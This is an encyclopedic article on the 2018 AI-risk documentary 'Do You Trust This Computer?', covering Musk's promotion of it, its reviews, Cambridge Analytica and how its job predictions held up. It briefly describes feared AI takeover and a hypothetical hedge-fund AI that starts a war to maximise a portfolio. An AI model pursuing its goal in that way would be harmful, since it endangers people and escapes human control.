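# "Do You Trust This Computer?": Chris Paine's 2018 documentary on AI risk and Elon Musk's promotion of it

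## How the film was made and what it contains

*Do You Trust This Computer?* is a 78-minute American documentary about the benefits and dangers of artificial intelligence. Chris Paine directed it, and it opened in Los Angeles on 5 April 2018. Most of the film consists of interviews with 26 people, from AI researchers to surgeons, about what computers can already do and what they might do next. Between the interviews are news footage and clips from films like *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. People remember the documentary mainly because of one interviewee, Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Musk paid for the public to stream it free over its opening weekend, and the press reported his on-screen warning about an "immortal dictator".

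Press reports differ in how they quote some of the film's lines. The best record of the wording is the dialogue list, a transcript of the speech and on-screen text in the theatrical cut. It comes from materials on the film from the Film Collaborative, which distributed it to festivals.

### Chris Paine and Elon Musk

Paine made a film about electric cars before he made one about AI. In 1997 he leased an EV1, an early electric car from General Motors (GM). When he tried to renew the lease several years later, GM told him that it was cancelling the programme, as Krinsky recounts in *And Then There Were None*. Paine responded with *Who Killed the Electric Car?* (2006), about the carmakers' destruction of as many as 5,000 electric vehicles. It had the third-highest takings of any documentary in 2006, according to the Film Collaborative's *Revenge of the Electric Car Press Kit* (2011).

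Paine began filming Musk for the sequel, *Revenge of the Electric Car* (2011). He spent three years following four people who were trying to bring the electric car back: Musk, Bob Lutz of GM, Carlos Ghosn of Nissan, and Greg "Gadget" Abbott, a neighbour of Paine's who converted petrol cars in a workshop. They gave him access on condition that he release nothing before 2011. Paine filmed Musk's company, Tesla, as it nearly went bankrupt, then recovered and sold shares to the public.

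By the time Paine wanted interviews about AI, he had known Musk, the most famous of his interviewees, for years, and their relationship was not detached. Paine told Ceaser (2011), in *Revenge of the Electric Car*, that "I ended up liking all the people more than I expected." Patton (2011), in *Another Wrong Turn for Chris Paine*, described the camera turning to show Paine at Tesla's delivery centre, buying a $125,000 Roadster. Patton disliked both car films and blamed their distortions on "too much love, and too little detachment". Paine and Musk sat on a panel together at the Tribeca festival that April and gave a joint radio interview in October. Musk was still recommending the film on Twitter in 2019, as CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Recommends You Watch This Movie* (2019) reported.

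### Neural networks, deep learning and superintelligence

Most of the recent AI in the film is some kind of neural network, a program with many adjustable connections that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. The connections link simple units, which researchers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. Researchers train the network by feeding it examples and repeatedly making small adjustments to the connections until it does its task better. Deep learning means training large networks with many layers of units between input and output.

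In the film, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research project, describes an early experiment. He asked the team to build the biggest neural network possible, on about a thousand computers, and "made it watch YouTube for a week". Nobody labelled anything in the videos. The team guessed that the network would learn to detect whatever appeared often, and when they looked inside it they found a neuron for human faces and, to their surprise, one for cats.

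"A neuron for cats" means a unit whose output rises when a picture contains a cat. The network had no word for cats and no information that they are animals. It could detect them without help because its task was to compress each image into a short description and rebuild the image from that. A unit that tracks cat faces helps with this when the images come from YouTube, where cats are common.

Some of the other explanations in this part of the film are rougher. In the middle of Ng's story, the writer Tim Urban describes a baby's brain, where success brings a reward and the reward strengthens the pathway behind it. This describes reinforcement learning reasonably well, the method DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary, used to train a program to play Atari games from the screen and the score, but the cat network got no rewards. Musk calls a neural net "something very close to a simulation of how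 the brain works", which considerably overstates a loose analogy. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, explains more usefully why these advances happened when they did, crediting mainly far more data and far better computers rather than one brilliant insight. Scott Phoenix of the AI company Vicarious adds that Google's algorithms were largely 1980s technology.

Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than any human at almost every mental task. Musk calls it "digital super intelligence". Nothing like it existed in 2018. A program that finds cats or wins at Go is narrow, meaning that it does one kind of thing, and much of the argument about AI risk at the time was over how far such programs were from general ability. CleanTechnica's *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2018) pointed out that the interviewees define AI differently because Paine interviewed them separately.

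### The argument about AI while Paine was filming

Paine has given two accounts of how the film began. According to the press kit, the Film Collaborative's *Artificial Intelligence Documentary Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), the idea came about three years before the release, when Paine plugged a phone into a laptop, saw the question "Do you trust this computer?" and realised that his answer was no. In The Pitt News' *Q&A*, the idea came from reading the physicist Stephen Hawking on the existential threat of superintelligence, which at first struck Paine as unlikely. The two accounts are compatible, since Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the phone incident dates from roughly 2015.

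People worried about AI also began to organise at that time. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded to reduce the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. In the film, Tegmark describes "this open letter" as a call to redirect the whole field towards beneficial AI, which better fits the institute's earlier letter of January 2015. Paine's crew also filmed a private dinner of the institute, though the dialogue list does not give its date. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, tells the guests there that the road AI is following "heads off a cliff".

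DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion in 2015, the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world's top-ranked player in 2017. Paine shows an old headline predicting that such victories might take a hundred years. Inverse reported that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing itself and beat the earlier program 100 games to nil.

Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014, when he wrote on Twitter that it was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. His fears varied. In Werner Herzog's 2016 documentary about the internet, he said that the biggest risk was an AI that "will follow the will of people that establish its utility function", the formula for what it tries to maximise. Fortune (2016) gives the example of a hedge fund whose AI, told to maximise a portfolio, bets on defence companies and then starts a war. In 2017 Musk argued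 for regulation at a meeting of US state governors and joined a letter to the United Nations. That September he called the race for AI the "most likely cause" of a third world war.

The Star's *Google's AI boss blasts Musk's scare tactics on machine takeover* (2017) described researchers at Google, Facebook and elsewhere as irritated by Musk's warnings about AI. John Giannandrea, then head of search and AI at Google, criticised Musk's position the same month without naming him. A few months later, Morris (2018) reported in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments* that Musk had complained that Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, had missed the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI with open-ended goals.

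In March 2018, less than a month before the premiere, Musk appeared at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. According to SXSW (2018), his first appearance was at a session for *Westworld*, the television series about rebellious robots. Its co-creator Jonathan Nolan, another of Paine's interviewees, then questioned Musk at a separate event. Musk said that AI "scares the hell out of me" and, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *7 Weird and Wild Things Elon Musk Said at SXSW*, that it was "far more dangerous than nukes". He told Nolan that he was not generally keen on government oversight but that AI was an exception.

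Giannandrea was hardly neutral, running AI at a company whose subsidiary DeepMind Musk singles out in the film. But Musk had interests too. By April 2018 he was:

- a co-founder of OpenAI, which he and other Silicon Valley figures had launched in 2015 to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, though he had left its board in February 2018;
- a co-founder and the chief executive of Neuralink, which was developing implants to connect brains to computers;
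- the head of Tesla, which was working on self-driving cars.

At the end of the film, Musk says that people will have to "either merge with AI or be left behind", which is roughly the argument for Neuralink, and that the least frightening future is one with "democratized AI", which had been the argument for OpenAI.

### Production and money

The dates of the interviews are not known. Paine told McMahon (2018), in *Interview with Writer/Director Chris Paine for 'Do You Trust this Computer'*, that there were hundreds of hours of them and that editing took a year. In the film, Urban talks about the 2016 US election as past, so his interview took place in November 2016 or later. Musk mentions DeepMind's work on the energy use of Google's data centres, which Google made public in July 2016. Since the year of editing had to fit in before April 2018, a fair guess is that much of the filming took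 place in 2016 and 2017.

Paine told The Pitt News that getting people to talk was "by far the hardest part". Leading researchers were earning seven-figure salaries, had no time, and did not want to look too cautious while so much government money was going into the field. Paine thought that women had even more to lose by speaking up, and he particularly credited Rana el Kaliouby, who ran a start-up, for going on camera.

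Jessie Deeter and Tiffany Asakawa produced the film, and Thaddeus Wadleigh was the cinematographer. Deeter and Wadleigh had both worked on the two car films. The writer, Mark Monroe, had written *The Cove* and *Icarus*, which both won the Oscar for best documentary. Paine's company, Papercut Films, made the film in association with Diamond Docs, the company of Monroe and the editor, Paul Crowder.

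It is not known who financed the production. Paine and Asakawa are credited as executive producers, but neither the press kit nor the credits list a financier. Musk, quoted in BroadwayWorld's *DO YOU TRUST THIS COMPUTER Documentary Now Streaming Online for Free* (2018), said he paid for the free weekend, which is separate from financing the film.

### Synopsis

The film opens with the creature's words to its maker in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein*, "You are my creator, but I am your master". Reel one starts with Hollywood's robots, which Nolan blames for teaching the public not to take the danger seriously, and moves on to phones, self-driving cars, cancer screening and the personal data that Google and others collect. In reel two, IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Ng's network learns to recognize cats, and several speakers predict that machines will take the jobs of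 drivers, clerks and radiologists. A surgeon who operates by robot admits to having forgotten how to operate the old way. Reel three goes from software that reads facial expressions and a humanlike robot in Osaka to autonomous weapons. Reel four covers the Future of Life Institute's dinner, DeepMind's game-playing programs and the case for fearing superintelligence, then shows an operation on a brain aneurysm and a discussion of whether a robot could be conscious. It ends on the beach at Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft says AI is now at the stage that aviation had reached there. Reel five covers the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Facebook's news feed, and Cambridge Analytica, a firm that sold micro-targeting, the use of personal data to send different political messages to different people. The speakers then discuss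 merging with machines, and Musk's "immortal dictator" remark is the last spoken line. A closing card describes AI as "a multi-billion dollar industry, with almost no regulations", and is followed by a dedication to Hawking, who had died three weeks before the premiere.

### The interviewees

The Film Collaborative's *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018) page credits 26 people. They fall roughly into five groups:

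- Researchers: Russell, Tegmark, Ng and Horvitz; David Ferrucci, who led the development of Watson; Hod Lipson of Columbia and Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka, who build robots; Jerry Kaplan and Michal Kosinski of Stanford.
- Company people: Musk; Phoenix of Vicarious; el Kaliouby of Affectiva, which makes the expression-reading software; Sean Gourley of Primer; Sebastian Thrun of Udacity; Justin Wisz of Vestorly; Shivon Zilis of OpenAI.
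- Writers: Nolan; Urban; the journalists John Markoff and Hannes Grassegger; James Barrat, author of *Our Final Invention*; the futurist Ray Kurzweil.
- Military experts: Christine Fox, a former US deputy secretary of defense, and Peter Singer, author of *Wired for War* (not the philosopher of the same name).
- Doctors: the neurosurgeon Brian Herman and the gynaecologist Enrique Jacome.

At least five of them had some tie to Musk, and Zilis's was the closest. The press kit gives only her OpenAI title, but Spirituality & Practice's *Do You Trust This Computer?* also lists her as project director at Neuralink. Near the end of the film, she and Musk, both from Neuralink, make the company's argument back to back. Zilis explains that people take in information quickly but put it out very slowly, and need better ways to interact with AI. Musk then says that AI must not be "the Other".

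The other ties to Musk are looser. He had put money into Phoenix's company, Vicarious, in 2014, and had given $10 million to Tegmark's institute in 2015. Urban had written long explanatory articles about Musk's companies with Musk's cooperation. Nolan, who speaks more often than almost anyone else in the film, was a friend of Musk's, according to *Elon Musk offers a dire warning about AI at SXSW* (Tracy, 2018). None of this shows that they said anything they did not believe, and Russell, who makes the most careful case for worry, had reached his view on his own.

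Paine thought most interviewees were "believers" in the technology who had built careers on it, which made their worries more telling. He had a point, but at least one of them, Ng, was a well-known skeptic about superintelligence who had compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. A viewer would not guess this from the film, in which Ng talks about Watson, cats and the job prospects of radiologists.

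## The free weekend and the reviews

### The first weekend

According to The Film Collaborative's press kit, the film premiered on Thursday 5 April 2018 at the Regency Village Theatre in Los Angeles and then ran at the Laemmle Monica, a cinema in Santa Monica. Digital Trends' *Documentary ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ free to stream* (2018) put the premiere at the Monica, probably a confusion with the later run. Musk came to the premiere with Nolan. Holley's *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence* (2018) quoted Musk telling the audience that AI would affect people's lives "in ways we can't even imagine right now".

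That night Paine's company and Cinetic Media, a firm that advises film-makers on sales and distribution, announced that anyone could stream the film free over the weekend at Musk's expense. In the announcement, which BroadwayWorld published, Musk said he was paying because it was important for a lot of people to see the film. After the weekend, viewers would have to rent or buy it.

On Friday morning Musk wrote on Twitter that "nothing will affect the future of humanity more than digital super-intelligence" and that the film was free until Sunday night. He had about 21 million followers there, according to Brown's *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*. A second tweet quoted the *Frankenstein* line that opens the film. Ducharme (2018), in *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, called this comparison with Frankenstein's monster "opaque", though it would have been clearer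 to anyone who had seen the film's opening.

The free period probably ended on Sunday night. The announced period ran from Thursday midnight to Saturday midnight, but IndieWire's *Elon Musk Wants You to Watch ‘Do You Trust This Computer?’* (2018), dated Sunday 8 April, still described the film as free "until later tonight". IndieWire may have relied on Musk's tweet, but GeekWire also gave Sunday as the last day, as did someone who posted the link on the forum of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning.

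The film streamed on its own website, almost certainly through Vimeo. The announcement and the forum link both led there, and the film's streaming page is on VHX, a service that Vimeo owns. Holley, citing a report by Mashable, wrote that Musk had paid for the film to stream on YouTube, and UK Tech News' *Elon Musk warns AI could become an ‘immortal dictator’* (2018) repeated this. The mistake may have begun with the trailer, which was probably on YouTube, since GeekWire took its still of Musk from there.

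### Five million views

On Saturday Musk tweeted that the film had had 5 million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018). The timing fits, since 36 hours after midnight on Thursday is noon on Saturday. Neither Vimeo nor the film-makers seem to have confirmed the number, and Musk did not explain what counted as a view.

A view could have meant anything from pressing play to watching all 78 minutes. One Slashdot reader got about nine minutes in before the stream froze, which might have counted as one view, and a reload as another. Musk later promoted a view count for his 2024 interview with Donald Trump on X (formerly Twitter) that was definitely loose. TheWrap's *Trump’s Elon Musk Interview Gets More Than 95 Million Views* explained that X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, and can count the same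 person more than once.

The film's views may have been counted more strictly than that. Still, 5 million views in a day and a half is nearly one for every four of Musk's followers, and probably far fewer people watched to the end. Musk did not reveal what he paid either.

### One quotation gets most of the coverage

Musk brought the film publicity that few documentaries get, but most of it was about him. Holley's story for The Washington Post led with his warning of an "immortal dictator", as did stories by CNBC, which Frontline reposted, and Firstpost in India. Business Insider India and Space.com also drew their headlines from the remark, with *Elon Musk warns that creation of 'god-like' AI could doom mankind* (2018) and *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, respectively. GeekWire called it the film's "money quote".

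The other 25 interviewees got much less space than Musk. Holley listed several of them, while UK Tech News named none. GeekWire's reporter had the impression that Horvitz, Ferrucci and Thrun were less afraid of a Terminator-style takeover than Musk was. The reporter also sided with Nolan, who had told Musk in Austin that he was keeping his brain "air-gapped", meaning unconnected to any network.

The film also arrived in the middle of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, over the firm's use of Facebook users' data. Farnor (2018) wrote in *VOD film review* that it "couldn't have come at a better time". Brown made the same connection, and noted that Paine was promoting the trailer on Facebook while Musk had joined the campaign to delete Facebook. Even so, the stories that led with Musk's remark were mostly about superintelligence rather than the use of personal data.

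### The later release

Most of the reviews came in August, when the film opened in New York. Its main appearances after the free weekend were:

- The CinemAmbiente environmental film festival in 2018, where it won the IREN Audience Award, according to The Film Collaborative.
- A week at Cinema Village in New York, from 17 to 23 August 2018.
- The 2018 Napa festival, which a copy of the film's Wikipedia article mentions.
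- Home streaming, which Rotten Tomatoes dates from 3 January 2019, although the film's website had offered it since April 2018 and Farnor found it on Amazon in Britain that same month.
- Schools and colleges, through the distributor ROCO Films, which sells licences for classes and public screenings.

The educational release has lasted longest. Cape Cod Community College streamed the film for a weekend in October 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT came out.

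### The score

Rotten Tomatoes, which reports the share of critics' reviews that are positive, gave the film 69% as of May 2026, based on only 13 reviews. A July 2026 copy of the film's Apple TV page lists nine positive and four negative reviews, with an average rating of 6.8 out of 10. Film School Radio reported a score of 75% at the end of August 2018. Nine positive reviews out of 12 would give that score, so one more negative review could explain the whole drop. With so few reviews, the critics' arguments matter more than the score.

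### Too much in too little time

The most common complaint was that the film covers too much too quickly. Noel Murray, in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case*, called it "breezy to a fault" and thought anyone already following the subject would learn little. Daphne Howland, in The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, “Do You Trust This Computer?”*, found nothing in it deeper than what the Sunday papers offer. Anderson (2018), in *From the Laptop Down*, noted many examples, "none particularly in depth". The running time supports them, since 26 interviewees in 78 minutes would average three minutes each even without the news footage and old film clips.

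MaryAnn Johanson, in *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review*, objected that the film conflated the danger of an AI that surpasses people and cares nothing for them with the abuse of personal data by people who hold a great deal of it. She accepted that the two are connected, because AI learns from data and could become better than humans at using it to manipulate people, but thought the film never made the connection properly. She also suggested that the material could fill a television series for weeks. According to a viewer's review from January 2019, Paine told the audience at a screening that the subject might have suited a series better.

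### Easy questions for the companies

Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* made a more damaging criticism, that Paine interviewed the people building AI without asking them to account for their work. The reviewer noted that the film shows el Kaliouby teaching first graders how Affectiva's software reads smiles and frowns, but leaves out that the company was developing it to help advertisers sell things like Coca-Cola. The reviewer also noted that Gourley predicts AI will displace millions of workers, but Paine does not ask him about his own part in this. Before founding Primer, Gourley had worked on algorithms that predicted insurgent activity in Iraq, and Primer's first customers included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm.

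Vice's reviewer also objected to the interviewees treating AI as inevitable. Kaplan calls machines "natural sociopaths" and cites the flash crash, but the reviewer answered that there is nothing natural about it if companies build AI to make as much money as possible. Paine ends the film with a card complaining that the industry has almost no regulations, though he could have asked its leaders what regulations would work and what their own companies were doing.

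This seems right. Paine may not have pressed people in the industry because he had trouble getting them to talk at all, but the film is weaker for it. It includes Gourley's predictions about other people's jobs but does not say who pays Primer.

### Who was missing

Howland also found no real discussion in the film of who builds these systems. She thought the lack of diversity in Silicon Valley could entrench a uniform elite, and that the economic system often put the wishes of "tech titans like Musk" ahead of ethics.

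The Verge's reviewer counted 23 men among the film's 26 experts. The review, which miTech-update reposted as *This Elon Musk-Approved Documentary Focuses on the Wrong Bits of AI* (2018), quotes Timnit Gebru, then an AI researcher at Microsoft, who called this a "difficult feat to achieve" given how many women worked in the field. In the street interviews, women and children chat about trusting their computers, and the film then cuts to confident male experts, a pattern the reviewer noted but presumed was unintentional.

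Paine's explanation that women had more to lose by speaking up may be true of women in companies. It is less convincing for researchers whose public work was about the harms of AI, such as two the reviewer named, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Kate Crawford of AI Now.

### The wrong parts of AI

The Verge's reviewer mainly objected to the film's priorities. The reviewer accepted that superintelligence might be a threat and that research on it had produced useful safety work, but argued that public attention is scarce. The reviewer compared the film to a documentary on city violence that ends by telling viewers to forget muggings because a neighbour could be building a nuclear bomb, and wanted more on police algorithms, automated surveillance, and biased data in criminal sentencing and hiring. An easy example would have been a Google program for filtering online comments,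 which rated the sentence "I am a gay black woman" as 87% toxic.

The reviewer also noted Musk's business interest in the film's proposed solution, merging with AI, and called the film "more misleading than informative".

The film covers quiz shows and a robot starfish, so its omission of bias is hard to defend. The objection to covering superintelligence is weaker. Part of that objection was that existing technology could not create conscious machines, but an AI can be dangerous without being conscious, as several Slashdot readers pointed out when the film came out. The argument about attention was also stronger in 2018, when superintelligence seemed more remote than it does now.

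Gebru is the only named AI researcher whose reaction to the film appears in these reviews. The Verge's reviewer also quoted unnamed scientists on Twitter who called it "gratuitous fear-mongering" and a "really good comedy". For a different view, GeekWire referred readers to general writing on AI by Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, rather than to any comment by him on the film.

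### The favourable reviews

Critics who liked the film mostly described it as fast, broad and frightening, but thought this suited a general audience. Ken Jaworowski of The New York Times called it "part-scary, part-spellbinding" and "a sleek and engaging watch". John DeFore of The Hollywood Reporter thought the film strained somewhat to contain its sprawling subject, but found it more thoughtful than some of its predecessors and considered Nolan an even better interviewee than Musk. Jennie Kermode of Eye for Film gave the strongest praise, writing that no earlier documentary had got "to grips with the crisis and opportunity humanity is facing". She warned viewers to pay attention, because Paine wastes no time.

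Film Threat's Alan Ng gave the film eight out of ten and found everyone in it credible, though he wondered whether Paine was "just trying to scare us". Movie Nation's *Documentary Review* (2018) called it "eye-opening, sometimes chilling". Farnor rated his fear at five before the film and seven afterwards. He singled out the starfish, a robot that teaches itself to move and then starts tracking the faces around it without prompting.

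Several of the harsher critics also liked parts of the film. Murray thought it was a lively introduction to what was probably the most important public issue of the time. Johanson and The Verge's reviewer praised the section on war, where Singer explains how submarine attacks on merchant ships went from unthinkable to normal. The film worked reasonably well as an introduction for people who had never thought about AI, but it had much less to offer anyone who wanted to know what to do about it.

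### What Paine wanted

Paine wrote in a *Director's Statement* on the film's website in August 2018 that, after several films about how technology could improve the future, he wanted to explore its "shadow side". He wanted to ask what the risks are, who is managing them, and what could go wrong. Vice's complaint is essentially that the film does not answer who is managing the risks, though it answers the other two questions at length.

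The statement also shows how much the press coverage differed from Paine's own priorities. He named autonomous weapons, not superintelligence, as the film's biggest concern. He was less reliable on Cambridge Analytica, writing of "our breaking coverage" although the scandal had been in the news for weeks before the premiere. Paine hoped the film would inspire people to keep technology working for the greater good, and thought public outcry was already making a difference.

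### The AI Doc

Eight years later, critics made some of the same complaints about *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. The film opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026, according to USC School of Cinematic Arts' *The AI Doc* (2026). TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* called it too little, too late, and faulted it for trying to cover everything. The Verge's *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece* granted that the directors had impressive access to AI companies but found little serious analysis in the film. Vice had made a similar complaint about Paine's documentary.

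Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* also accused the new film of treating unequal views as equal, for instance by setting the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Nobody could have made that objection to Paine's film, which critics had faulted for too much alarm.

Roher and Tyrell's film has more than 40 interviewees, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the Sundance Institute's *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. Musk, by then the head of an AI company, declined to take part.

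## The film's claims about AI already in use, and what happened next

Most of the film is about AI that people were already using in 2018 or that the speakers expected soon. Many of its claims can now be checked. The speakers were often right about the direction of change but wrong about its speed. Cambridge Analytica, their most topical example, turned out to be one of the weakest.

| Claim | Speaker | By late 2026 |
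|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica allegedly used AI to push through Brexit and Trump's election | Jonathan Nolan | Almost no role in Brexit; no good evidence that it swung the US vote |
| Four million US drivers will be unemployed "soon" | James Barrat | Wrong so far |
| The Baxter robot will replace three workers | James Barrat | Its maker closed in October 2018 |
| A 40-year career just reading scans could be "a challenge" | Andrew Ng | Too early to judge, but radiologists are in demand |
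| Autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction | Stuart Russell | Plausible for cheap drones in large numbers; no treaty bans them |
| The flash crash was algorithms responding to algorithms | Justin Wisz | Partly right, but a human decision to sell came first |
| Machines will learn to understand in three to five years | David Ferrucci | Roughly right, through a method he doubted |
| The industry has "almost no regulations" | Closing card | Out of date, especially in the EU |

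### Cambridge Analytica

Nolan hedges this claim heavily, saying that Cambridge Analytica "allegedly uses AI to push through" Brexit and Trump's election and that, "if we believe the hype", both are connected to software created by a professor at Stanford. Paine then cuts to Michal Kosinski at Stanford, who says he described the method in 2013 and warned against it. Kosinski did not build the firm's software, though a viewer could easily conclude that he did.

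Kosinski helped to show that Facebook "likes" could stand in for a personality test. He, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel studied over 58,000 volunteers for *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). Given one person from each group, their model could tell a Democrat from a Republican 85% of the time, and a gay man from a straight man 88% of the time. This is easier than labelling a single stranger. Some of the patterns made no obvious sense, such as the University of Cambridge's example that liking curly fries went with high intelligence.

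Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the same university, turned the idea into a product for Cambridge Analytica's parent company, SCL, in 2014. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out how it worked in its complaint against the firm, the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019):

1. A survey company paid about 250,000 to 270,000 Americans a few dollars each to answer questions and let Kogan's app read their Facebook profiles.
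2. The app also collected the names, birthdays, locations and likes of their Facebook friends, another 50 to 65 million people. Facebook was phasing out this kind of access, but older apps like Kogan's had a year's grace.
3. Kogan trained a model on the paid volunteers' answers and likes, then used it to guess the personalities of the friends, who had answered nothing.
4. Kogan's company matched the scores to US voter records, eventually for about 30 million people.

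The firm could then send different advertisements to different kinds of voter. Its chief executive, Alexander Nix, liked to use gun rights as an example. An anxious voter would see a burglar's hand smashing a window, and a traditional one would see a man and a child shooting ducks.

About half the survey participants at first refused to give the app access. They were therefore promised that the app would not download their names or anything else that identified them, but it did collect their Facebook IDs. The FTC later found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived participants.

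The film never mentions Kogan, and Kogan and Kosinski disagree about how close Kosinski came to joining the project. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), Kogan told British MPs that Stillwell had refused to hand over an earlier dataset, but that he, Stillwell and Kosinski then proposed making personality predictions for SCL. Kogan said SCL dropped Stillwell and Kosinski because they wanted $500,000. Kosinski's version is in *Cambridge Analytica exposed* (2016), which Hannes Grassegger, another of the film's interviewees, co-wrote. Kosinski recalls considering an offer, looking up SCL, finding that it influenced elections, and breaking off contact with Kogan.

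Both men had reputations to protect, but Kosinski did not do the work in either account. According to the University of Cambridge Psychometrics Centre's *Statement on politics*, Kogan formally assured the university that SCL had received none of Kosinski's or Stillwell's data or models.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data regulator, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and over 300,000 documents. In its final letter to Parliament in October 2020, the ICO (2020) concluded that Cambridge Analytica had not been involved in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries about data from UKIP, a party that campaigned to leave the EU. The data SCL received from Kogan could not have helped the Leave side because it was about American voters.

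The regulator did suspect that the 2016 US campaign had used some of the data, but could not tell which data or where. Ian Lucas, a former MP, objected to people reading the letter as an acquittal. In *Brexit Spin Masters Jump on Unconvincing Cambridge Analytica Conclusions* (Lucas, 2020), he stressed that it confirmed the use of unlawfully obtained Facebook data to support Trump. He was right that the case was serious, but the letter is less definite than he suggested.

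The ICO also found that most of the technology was free, widely available software, and that some of the firm's own staff worried about their bosses' claims about it. In the film, Nix boasts of having four or five thousand data points on every American adult. The ICO thought a similar claim in SCL's marketing may have been exaggerated, since the amount of data varied greatly from person to person.

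The personality scores were poor too. Kogan estimated that they were right on all five traits for about 1% of people and wrong on all five for about 6%, and that assuming everyone was average would have worked better. He had reason to play the scores down, but others also doubted them. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist, told the US Senate in May 2018 that using likes to predict personality and target advertisements effectively was "implausible", as Mcneil reported in *Did Cambridge Analytica sway the election?* (2018).

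Later research suggests that the film's concern about political persuasion by AI was justified, but that its account of the mechanism was wrong. MIT News reported an experiment in which targeted political advertisements worked better than other tactics, but targeting people by several characteristics was no more effective than targeting them by one.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had almost 77,000 British adults discuss politics with chatbots. The most persuasive chatbot moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. In an earlier test of the same kind of chatbot, over a third of the effect remained a month later. Giving chatbots personal information about the user added only 0.43 points on average. Telling them to pack in facts and evidence increased their persuasiveness much more, but the methods that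 made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The effect extends beyond opinions to political behaviour, on which *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects. The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot, whereas a campaign would first have to get voters to do so.

### Drivers, robots and radiologists

Barrat makes the film's most confident predictions about jobs. He says, "There are four million professional drivers in the United States. They're unemployed soon." Four million was a reasonable count if it included delivery, bus and taxi drivers. His next figure, seven million people doing data entry, was unreasonable. The US government counted only around 200,000 data entry keyers at the time, so Barrat must have included many other kinds of office work.

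Driverless vehicles have not eliminated truck-driving jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* puts the number of heavy-truck drivers at 2,235,100 in 2024 and projects 4% growth by 2034, about the average for all occupations. But Waymo now carries paying passengers in several American cities without anyone at the wheel, and Aurora began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025. Sebastian Thrun's milder prediction in the film, that driverless cars will eventually replace Uber and Lyft drivers, could still come true.

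Barrat was less accurate about Baxter, a two-armed factory robot with an animated face. He wrongly says that it can do "almost anything we can do with our hands". He also says that it costs about a year's minimum wage and will replace three workers because it never gets tired. Baxter went on sale at $22,000, when a full-time worker on the federal minimum wage earned about $15,000 a year, so his price comparison was only slightly generous.

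Baxter's maker, Rethink Robotics, closed on 3 October 2018, six months after the premiere. Crowe (2018) interviewed a dozen of its former distributors and installers for *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown*. The robot had springs in its joints, which made it safe to stand beside but imprecise and hard to control. One distributor sold none in its first year. Universities liked Baxter much more than factories did, and bought a good portion of the first thousand or so robots that Rethink sold.

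Factories still wanted robots. Universal Robots, a rival whose arms did what factories needed, had sold 25,000 of them by September 2018. Rethink has since come back, according to ASME's *Rethink Robotics Returns*.

Ng was more careful, saying in the film that "a 40 year career in radiology just reading images" could be a challenge for new graduates. His claim can't be fully tested until the late 2050s, and it covers only reading images, while radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and carry out procedures. So far the profession is doing well. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that average pay had risen to $520,000.

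Brian Herman, the film's neurosurgeon, was right that computers would be useful for reading mammograms. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, radiologists with AI support did 44% fewer readings without missing more cancers. Radiologists stayed in demand even though the software worked.

### Young workers

The film's most accurate prediction about jobs may be one of its vaguest. Sean Gourley says people go to college to become doctors, accountants or journalists, and it is "unclear that there's going to be jobs there for you." By 2026 the clearest signs of trouble were among young people starting office careers, not among drivers or factory workers.

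Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs to AI. But since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown about 10% in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier, this gap was 15%. Older workers show no such gap.

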